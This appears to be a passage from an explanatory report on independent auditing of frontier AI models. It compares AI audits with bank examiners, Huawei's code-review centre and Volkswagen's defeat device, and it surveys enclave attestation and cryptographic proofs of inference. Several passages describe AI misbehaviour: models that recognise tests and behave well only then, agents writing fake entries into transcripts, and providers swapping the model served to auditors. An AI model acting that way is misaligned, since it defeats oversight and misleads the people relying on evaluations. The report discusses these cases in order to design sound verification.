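Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that the true share was 59%, so auditors had falsely passed at least 52 of every 100 factories. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where honest measurements would be unlikely to cluster.

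The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The factories also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This reduction is especially valuable because more accurate reports would do little for people breathing the pollution if the factories ignored the reports.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same period and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from giving the work to more honest people.

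The experiment can't show which change caused the improvement, because factories under the new rules got all four. Random assignment may have removed auditors' fear of losing a client, or auditors may have cared mostly about the re-checks. The changes may also have worked only in combination, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no re-checks could save effort by inventing the numbers. To separate the four effects fully, the researchers would have needed a group for each of the 16 possible combinations, with about 30 factories in each. The accuracy bonus gives a partial clue because it started a year after the other changes, but by then auditors also had more experience of the re-checks.

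For someone designing a scheme, the package is still good evidence that independence can be improved quite quickly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a rating and assignment system to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and this system resembles one part of the package. The Gujarat results don't show how well that part would work without central payment and re-checks.

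Two features of the Gujarat case would also be hard to copy in AI auditing. The engineers could get an independent reading by putting their own instrument in the same chimney, whereas a second AI auditor would usually have to use the same developer endpoint as the first. The regulator could punish factories that broke the limit, which gave their owners a reason to respond to an honest report.

### There is no bank to write to

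Financial auditors get their best evidence from outsiders who already have their own knowledge of the fact being checked. For most questions about an unreleased model, there is no such outsider. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, outside records covered only the victim's side.

A cloud company might be able to confirm how much computing power a developer rented, which would help an auditor look for an undisclosed training run. It probably couldn't confirm which checkpoint answered the auditor's questions. It may also have an interest in the outcome. Amazon and Google, for example, supply computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it. An accountant would have to consider that relationship before relying on confirmation from either company.

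Financial auditors also have a settled standard to measure a company against. They may argue about the value of a loan, but accounting rules define what they are estimating, and an error counts as material if it is large enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. AI auditors still need to agree on what they are measuring. METR's two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a choice about how to count cheating, and better evidence from OpenAI wouldn't settle that choice.

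The third difference is legal. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and American securities regulators generally won't accept accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so managers fear a disclaimer. If an AI auditor says it couldn't reach a conclusion, the developer may be embarrassed, but in most places it can still release the model, and it can often refuse the audit.

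But many of the accounting rules don't depend on a bank or a statute. An AI auditor can choose its own samples, refuse to rely on interviews alone, test records for completeness and state what a missing document might have changed. These practices would catch many accidental errors and some careless deceptions. They would be much less effective against a developer that controlled every record and kept them consistent. Brundage and colleagues say that only their highest level of assurance can rule out serious deception, and they don't think that level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

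### The bank-examiner analogy

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded AI evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced its arrangement with METR in October, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

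METR's access at Anthropic is quite similar to that of examiners at the largest American banks. The examiners work on the premises, use internal systems and speak to staff. METR's team has Anthropic laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as the company's own risk staff.

Bank supervision is a poor analogy for the powers of the evaluators Amodei proposed. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, described the difference to CNBC, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Regulators can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators can investigate and report, but have no legal power to stop a model's training or release. Hill thinks that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions,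 the result looks a lot like an internal compliance department.

Legal powers also improve the evidence. A bank can't lawfully turn examiners away when their questions become uncomfortable, and obstructing an examination is a federal crime, so an employee who considers hiding a file has to weigh the risk of prison. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR, which may work very well while relations are good.

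*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because it lacks sufficient independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the independence rules for accountants, and adds that it has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end its access at will. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes independence among its criteria and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR depends on Anthropic operationally to some extent, because it works there on equipment that Anthropic can take back.

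Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as worthless, because METR can publish its assessment and say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Bank examiners generally can't do this, since the law keeps most of their findings confidential. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, people would notice. Publicity constrains a company that wants customers and governments to trust it, though it works too slowly to stop a dangerous training run within a week.

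Bank supervision is also a flawed model. Hill acknowledges that examiners failed to prevent major bank collapses and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks they supervise. Politicians and regulators can also weaken examiners' powers. Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands* reports on a new American rule that narrows what examiners can criticise and potentially enforce. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a main bank regulator, defended the rule as a way to focus supervision, not dilute it. Still, a bank that dislikes its examiners has to persuade a regulator or a legislature to restrain them, while Anthropic could restrain its auditors by its own decision.

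## What do security reviews and emissions tests show?

The UK had an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic long before AI companies did. Since 2010, British reviewers have examined products from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, in a building that Huawei pays for. They read the company's source code, the human-readable instructions that engineers turn into a program. For years the reviewers couldn't show that this code had produced the software running in British phone networks.

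### A review centre that Huawei paid for

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, after the government raised concerns that China might exploit flaws in Huawei's equipment to spy on British networks or disrupt them. Its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, but Huawei employed them. In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this arrangement in *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, calling it self-policing. The committee had at first assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the centre, and it wanted GCHQ to employ the staff.

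The UK government decided against this. Its December 2013 review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, concluded that reviewers who worked for Huawei would have the best access to its code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for anyone else. The government instead gave GCHQ the leading role in senior appointments and created an oversight board to report each year on the centre's competence and independence. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

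The HCSEC arrangement was in some ways stronger than those Anthropic and OpenAI set up in 2026. The NCSC had the final say on which products HCSEC examined, and HCSEC sent its findings to Huawei, the NCSC and the affected phone companies at the same time. Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate because it wanted to show other governments that they could trust its equipment.

### Did the reviewed code produce the running software?

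A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine-readable file that telecoms equipment runs. Reviewers can find flaws much more easily in source code, but their findings apply to a network only if its binaries came from the code they read. HCSEC therefore tried to compile Huawei's source code and compare the result with the binary Huawei had released. The oversight board calls a match "binary equivalence".

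HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the reviewers only part of the code, for the features that British phone companies had bought. The staff may have thought this selection was sensible. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017.

The binaries still didn't match, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* explained that Huawei's own engineers couldn't reliably build the same binary twice. Huawei and HCSEC worked on four products and fixed one, a piece of broadband equipment. No British phone company could use the fixed version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

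The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* lists the causes. The machines that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds, some compilers produced different results from the same code, and some components had the same version number but different contents. HCSEC had reported many of these faults in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board accepted that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated, according to the official summary of its report that year. In 2018 and 2019 it offered only "limited assurance", partly because HCSEC couldn't match the code it had read to the software in use. The NCSC concluded that matching products one at a time was impractical on any useful scale, and that Huawei should rebuild its whole process for making software.

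HCSEC had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. The board still considered this a special project for the UK rather than a normal result of Huawei's process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. Four phone companies were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each one separately.

Huawei promised binary equivalence for all the network products it sold in the UK from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* confirms that eight builds met the standard in 2020, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Huawei kept the wider promise. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual reports since. By then the government had banned new Huawei equipment from 5G networks, partly because American sanctions were forcing Huawei to change its components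 and making its products harder to assess.

A match would not have shown that the software was safe. HCSEC found several hundred vulnerabilities and other faults in 2018 alone. In one product, programmers appeared to use a safe function for copying data, but a line elsewhere in the code replaced it with an unsafe one. In the binary for one of the product's circuit boards, HCSEC found that about 11% of direct calls to data-copying functions went to unsafe versions. HCSEC's oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

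Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the 2019 report confirmed that there were no "backdoors", or hidden ways in (Huawei, 2019). The board had made a weaker claim, that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had found resulted from Chinese state interference. Reviewers can't rule out a backdoor unless they can establish which code is running.

### Is the tested checkpoint the deployed model?

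AI auditors face the same problem as HCSEC. They test a checkpoint, and their findings apply to the model customers use only if it has the same weights.

Software engineers use reproducible builds to check that a distributed program came from its published source code. Several independent people compile the same code with the same tools and settings on their own machines, then compare the resulting binaries bit for bit. Engineers first have to remove accidental differences, such as the timestamps that many tools write into the file. If all the binaries match the one the company distributes, users no longer have to take the company's word for where it came from. The check can still miss tampering if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because they will all produce the same compromised binary.

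For an AI model, the closest equivalent would be repeating the training with the same code and data, then comparing the weights. This would be extremely expensive for a frontier model, and the weights would almost certainly differ even if the developer had been honest. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

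Thousands of chips share the work of training a large model, and the order in which they combine their results can vary. Each variation changes the results slightly, and every later step builds on that change. The differences can grow faster in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, and one changed word can lead to a different answer. Engineers can make small training runs repeatable by fixing the order of every operation, but this is slower and much harder on a large system. An auditor who repeated the training and got different weights therefore couldn't tell whether the developer had hidden some training data.

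Comparing stored weights is much easier. The tested checkpoint and the deployed model are both files, so an auditor can compare them directly or compare their cryptographic fingerprints. Either method would detect a change to even one number. The comparison shows whether the audit covered the deployed weights, but not how the developer trained the model.

A mismatch may have a harmless cause. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes most of the numbers but may have little effect on behaviour. Compression is quick compared with training, and engineers can usually make it exactly repeatable. The auditor could compress the tested checkpoint in the same way and compare the result with the deployed file, much as HCSEC compiled Huawei's code. The auditor should also run some tests on the compressed version, in case compression weakened a safeguard.

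The auditor also has to match the hidden instructions, filters and other software around the deployed model. Huawei's experience suggests that this will take little work if the developer already records exactly what it deploys and when, but a great deal if someone has to reconstruct that record afterwards. If a developer can't say which weights and filters it was using on a given day, the auditor should report that as a problem in itself.

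### Security reviews with a scope the client chooses

The board protested in 2021 when a contractual matter limited, in practice, the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC evaluated. In ordinary security reviews, the client usually decides what to include.

In a common type of security review called SOC 2, an accounting firm examines how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. The company describes the system it wants examined. The review must cover security, and the company can choose to add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. An AI developer could describe only the service it sells to customers and get a clean Type 2 report that doesn't cover the computers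 that train its models.

In a penetration test, a company pays security experts to try to break into its systems. The contract lists the systems they may attack, the dates and any forbidden methods, such as tricking employees into revealing passwords. Such limits are reasonable because a careless attack could interrupt a hospital's service or damage a supplier's computers. But finding no flaws in a public website is very weak evidence that the internal network holding a model's weights is secure.

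Readers can find most exclusions if they know where to look:

| Part of the security report | What it may exclude | What to ask about an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| System description or list of targets | Systems outside the stated boundary | Which checkpoints, products and internal uses did the auditor examine? |
| Dates | Changes before or after the review | Did the developer change the model after the last test? |
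| Suppliers | Controls run by another company, such as a cloud provider | Who ran the computers, and did anyone check them? |
| Duties left to customers | Protections that the company doesn't provide itself | Which filters or settings does the conclusion assume? |
| Permitted methods | Attacks that the testers couldn't try | Could the auditor fine-tune the model or speak freely to staff? |
| Detailed test results | Controls that failed, or that nobody tested | Which tests failed, stopped early or never ran? |

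A badge on a company's website shows none of this. Companies often share the full SOC 2 report only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public can't read the exclusions.

HCSEC's annual reports are more open. EY, the accounting firm that also audited Wirecard, checked each year whether HCSEC was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and in 2018 it found no major concerns. The board also published a list of what the audit excluded. EY did not assess the skill of the staff, the quality of their tests or whether the overall arrangement was appropriate. It also did not assess who could enter the building or log in to its computers, a significant omission from an audit of independence.

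A client that pays for a review can still get a useful one if the report is precise about what it covers. In 2025 Huawei obtained a security certificate for network-management software. The title page of *Certification Report Huawei iMaster MAE V100R024C10SPC210* (Kvassnes, 2025) lists Huawei as both sponsor and developer, along with the laboratory that did the evaluation and the exact software version. An AI audit that identifies a model only by its public name is less precise.

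### The car that recognised its test

Volkswagen was proved to have built cars that recognised an official emissions test and polluted less during it. Regulators traditionally measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. This setup made results easy to compare, but it also made the test easy to recognise.

Volkswagen's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These readings closely matched the conditions of the official test. When a car is tested on rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody needs to steer. When the software detected a test, it switched the emissions controls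 fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California. The team drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the cars on rollers in a laboratory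 run by California's air regulator.

On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) said in a later presentation that the study had only about $69,000 in funding.

These figures didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because cars often pollute more on the road than in a laboratory, for instance when drivers accelerate harder or climb steeper hills. A study of 11 major markets, summarised by ICCT (2017), found that cars and other light vehicles with diesel engines emitted 2.3 times the limit on average in real driving. Volkswagen's excess was much larger, but road measurements alone couldn't show why.

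After the EPA and the California regulator demanded an explanation for the high emissions, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015, more than a year after the study, that its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software.

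An AI auditor who gets different answers through an audit key than through an undisclosed account would be in much the same position as the West Virginia researchers. The difference would justify an investigation, but the auditor would usually have no regulator to make the developer explain it.

### Tests the maker can't predict

Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told car manufacturers that it would add checks for such software to its own tests. It would also stop relying only on laboratory testing, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). The EU was already preparing a similar change before the scandal. ICCT (2014) describes a working group that was adding real-driving tests to the approval process for new cars, and from 2017 the EU required new types of car to pass one.

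Regulators kept laboratory tests when they added road tests, because traffic and weather make every drive different and comparing cars fairly requires a standard test. AI auditors also need fixed question sets to compare models, but they should add tests that the developer hasn't seen and can't easily recognise.

An AI model can be harder to test independently than a car. The West Virginia researchers could drive a car already on sale on public roads, but an auditor can't take an unreleased model out of the developer's systems. For a model used only inside the company, the closest equivalent to a road test may be a random sample of transcripts from ordinary work, though these still come from the developer's records.

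Volkswagen's cars produced excess emissions throughout normal driving, so even a short trip could reveal them, whereas a model may misbehave only rarely. A model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to do so.

Volkswagen's cars had the same software in the laboratory as on the road, so checking that the tested cars matched those on sale would not have caught the cheating. An auditor could likewise prove that a developer had deployed exactly the weights it tested and still miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Realistic testing can expose such a model, but good results stop being informative if the developer later replaces the model. An AI auditor therefore needs to confirm that the deployed weights match the tested ones and also test the model in conditions the developer doesn't control.

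## Can evidence from the developer's systems be made verifiable?

Cryptography and special chips can produce records that are very hard to forge, even on computers the developer runs, so an auditor doesn't have to take a developer's word that it deployed the weights it tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype that combines these tools.

### One audit run

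Suppose an auditor has 500 private questions and a developer has secret weights, and neither wants to show its material to the other.

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. This is a short string, often 64 characters long, which a program called a hash function can compute from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same string. Publishing it reveals nothing useful about the weights, but prevents the developer from testing one checkpoint and later attaching the result to another. The auditor also makes a fingerprint of the questions and grading code, so that the auditor can't change the test after seeing the answers.

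The fingerprint doesn't show which file ran, so the test takes place in an enclave. The enclave loads a published program, starts with empty memory and creates an encryption key. The developer uses the key to send in the weights, and the auditor uses it to send in the questions. Whoever operates the computer can't read this material or alter it unnoticed. This stops the developer from learning the questions or editing answers during the test, and the auditor from copying the weights.

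Anyone can claim to be running an enclave, so the chip has to provide evidence of it. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. The hardware attestation is a statement about the loaded program that the chip signs with this key. The program calculates the fingerprints of the weights and the test, and the signed statement ties them to the result. If the developer sent the auditor's questions to a safer checkpoint, the statement would contain the wrong fingerprint for the weights.

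The signature covers only what the program measures. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that not all deployments measure the model file, and a hidden instruction could escape measurement in the same way. The design for funding agencies in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) therefore measures the prompt template, scoring rules and security settings along with the code and weights. The agency also publishes the approved fingerprints in advance, so it can't later change its definition of a correct set-up.

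A genuine statement can also be out of date. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the enclaves behind WhatsApp's AI features and reported that the signed statements originally contained neither a time nor a random number from the user's device, so the device couldn't tell a new statement from an old one (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An auditor can rule out old statements by sending a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs.

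The signed result then goes into a tamper-evident log. The log has its own fingerprint, calculated from all its entries, so deleting or changing an old entry changes the fingerprint. Outsiders need to keep copies of these fingerprints. Otherwise, the developer could rewrite the log to remove a bad result and recalculate the fingerprints without anyone noticing.

The developer could still repeat a test and log only the run it liked. An auditor that keeps its test questions private would notice, because the auditor has to send them in for every run. For the developer's own tests, the enclave could log the start of each run, so that an abandoned run leaves an entry without a result.

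The last step is to compare the tested model with the released one. In the prototype's design, a customer's prompt also goes to an enclave. This enclave looks up the audit in the log, calculates the fingerprint of the weights it has received, and stops if the fingerprint doesn't match the one in the audit. Otherwise, the customer gets an answer with a signed statement that links the answer to the audited model and its score. This prevents the developer from switching models after the audit. It would also work for a model used only internally, as long as employees reached it through enclaves too.

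If the developer serves its customers from ordinary computers, it can show the auditor a file with the right fingerprint and run a different model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a provider that serves users one model and answers every verification request from another. The paper proposes that the provider commit to a compact record of each ordinary session as it happens, before it knows which sessions will be checked. This added at most 2.1% overhead to running the model when the server handled 32 requests at once.

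If the developer compresses the model before release, the prototype can run the compression inside an enclave and sign the fingerprints of the original and compressed models. This links the two models much as a reproducible build links a program to its source code.

### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their Amazon enclaves could not use GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes about four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at about 22 times that of a GPU, but the prices they list, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, imply about 48 times.

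Fitting the model into the enclave also required compressing it to four bits per weight. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, which ran on the GPU and had room for longer inputs. In a test of dangerous abilities, a similar loss would make the model look safer than the version customers use.

Newer GPUs can themselves run in a protected mode, which removes most of the delay. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that this mode reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 by 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested models of up to 397 billion parameters on the newer B200 and measured a loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software. The loss was 30–40% with standard software, and 10–13% when training on eight GPUs.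 Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

### The Gemini test

In August 2026, Google let two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Anthropic and the UK's AISI had tried the method in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions.

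In a test like this, each side has to approve the program the enclave will run, but each also has code it wants to keep secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a solution in which either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator can then approve code it hasn't read, because that code can't send the prompts out.

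The pilot didn't fully meet this standard. Rebuilding Gemini from approved open-source parts would have taken too much work, so some of Google's code stayed in the enclave without outside inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

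Someone who suspected Google of switching the model would therefore still have to trust Google at a critical step. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. The pilot is much better evidence that enclaves can keep a commercial model and a private test confidential, which was its stated purpose.

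AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published no safety score. The protection added less than 5% computing overhead, according to Nvidia figures that the partners cite. MINT Research reports that the main expense was reviewing code and negotiating legal agreements. The model fitted on a single GPU, but the largest models would need an enclave that spans many GPUs on several machines, which is the partners' next goal.

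### Proofs that don't need a special chip

A developer can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, which researchers call verifiable inference. The strictest form uses a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the weights with the published fingerprint turned a given prompt into a given answer, without revealing anything else. The auditor wouldn't have to trust a chip maker or see the weights.

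The proof is hard to produce because it has to cover every step of the calculation, which typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model of up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives proving times of hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models like LLaMA-2. At 300 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take almost two days.

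*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. Each layer's proof is only about 7 kilobytes, and the auditor checks the set of proofs against the model's announced identity. But the paper reports sizes for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2.

Anchuri and colleagues save time by checking only a sample of the calculation. The developer commits to every activation in the model's run. The auditor picks one number in the output at random and checks that it follows from the previous layer's activations and the correct weights. The auditor then picks one of those activations, checks it the same way, and continues back to the prompt. An isolated check in an early layer would often pass even if the developer had run a different model, because two models' activations tend to differ only in later layers.

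Producing the evidence takes milliseconds. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the check caught every substitution between models that behaved very differently. The check would suit an auditor who worries that the developer is using a much smaller model, but it gives less assurance about a model the developer has fine-tuned slightly to refuse a few dangerous requests. It also reveals some of the activations and weights, so a developer may not agree to it.

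An auditor with access to the weights can verify an answer by running the model again. *DiFR* (2025) has the provider send a compact fingerprint of its activations, which the verifier compares with the activations from its own run. This confirms the model's calculations but not how the provider chose each word from the resulting probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses a related method to compare the words themselves, which can detect four-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Most auditors of closed models don't have the weights, so a trusted third party or an enclave would have to rerun the model.

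Researchers are also working on proofs of training, which would show that a stated procedure and dataset produced the weights. Repeating the training can't show this, because even an honest developer would get slightly different weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The estimates add up timings of individual operations on artificial data, using one 512-token sequence at a time, so they come from a much smaller task than training a frontier model. Of these options, only enclaves are close to practical for a safety test with hundreds of long answers.

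### Grading the whole audit

An enclave doesn't make an auditor independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system? | Whose tampering would the evidence reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model version, filters, tools and hosting | Nobody's, because it is the system's own account |
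| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The AI system's |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Also the company's, if it changes a record after logging it |
| 3 | An outside body that appoints and pays the auditor and gives it enforceable access | No AI components, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Also the company's, if it fabricates a record before logging it |

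The lowest of the three grades decides the overall grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that strength elsewhere can't compensate for a weakness, because a company seeking an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the audited model as its analyst, however good its evidence was. The Hugging Face investigators would have lost marks because OpenAI's own model did most of their analysis.

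The question about shared tools matters because similar AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If *n* reviewers each have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent reviewers. The correlation is 0 when their misses are unrelated and 1 when they always miss the same things. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and adding more would never bring the total above two.

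Buying models from different companies may provide less independence than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Those judges rated text, so auditing tools might do better or worse. But the result is a good reason to have people or simple programs recheck the most important findings.

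Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that, of the faults an audited AI agent missed and a conventional internal audit could in principle see, the audit would report only 5.9%. This figure comes from assumed values, not measurements. In their example, an internal team checks the agent with a second one from the same model family. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that both agents share. Of 100 faults that the first agent missed, the second would also miss the 90 with a shared cause and catch about 9.9 of the other ten. They assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches, which leaves 5.9.

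Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation covers only faults that leave a trace in the company's logs. If an employee can rewrite the logs to hide a fault, the audit's calculated chance of finding it is zero, whatever the other values are.

The same model shows a weakness in using the lowest grade as the overall grade. An internal team with grade 3 tools and evidence gets an overall grade of 1, yet it would report 51.6% of the faults in the category where it does worst. An audit with grade 2 on all three questions gets a higher overall grade but would report 45.8%. These percentages are no more reliable than the 5.9%, but they show why Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades, not only the lowest.

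### When the developer owns the chips

Even grade 3 evidence depends on the security of the chip. With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever verifies the signatures instead of the developer. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks that defeated these protections on recent Intel and AMD chips and undermined Nvidia's attestation. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against attackers with physical access.

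This matters more in an AI audit than in ordinary cloud computing. A bank that rents an enclave mainly worries about hackers and curious employees of the cloud company, while an AI auditor may have to worry about the company that owns the building and the chips. An attack of this kind would still require equipment and skilled staff, so it would take much more work than adding a routing rule, and more people would probably know about it.

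The auditor could reduce the risk by running the test in a data centre that belongs to neither side, though the developer would then have to trust the operator with its weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to defeat all of them to produce consistent false records. However, this repetition also makes the weights and the questions easier to steal, because a thief would need to defeat only one enclave.

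### Genuine records can be incomplete

A signature shows that nobody has changed a record since the chip signed it, but not that the record covers everything relevant. A developer could give an auditor 1,000 genuine signed transcripts from its internal use of a model after running another 9,000 sessions on computers that don't log anything. Better cryptography wouldn't reveal the missing sessions, because the 1,000 transcripts are genuine.

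Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a statement of whether the recording finished, what larger set it came from, and what its makers left out and why. Without this information, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part it has seen. The developer could lie in these statements too, but the auditor can test a specific claim such as "all sessions in June". It could compare the number of sessions with the computing power the developer used that month, or ask employees for example sessions and look for them in the log.

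Signing a transcript also can't correct fake entries that an agent has already written into it, as agents did in the Hugging Face case. To prevent this, the software that carries out the agent's commands should record them somewhere the agent can't reach.

### A proved run of a poor test

If a harness lacks the tools a model needs, the enclave will still sign the resulting low score. Meta's hacking tests were poorly set up, and a perfect attestation would not have made them any less misleading.

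Attestation makes a poor test easier to correct. Because the log identifies the exact weights, questions and code, a later auditor with access to them can change only the harness and run the test again. If the score jumps, the auditor will know that the new harness caused it, rather than a change the developer made to the model.

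## Who should set the terms, and how should limits be reported?

A later auditor can rerun a signed test with a better harness only if someone gives it access to the weights, questions and code. At present, the developer nearly always decides whether to give that access. Lawmakers have started to take parts of that decision away from developers, but most of their rules still let a developer pick its own auditor.

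### What the law requires now

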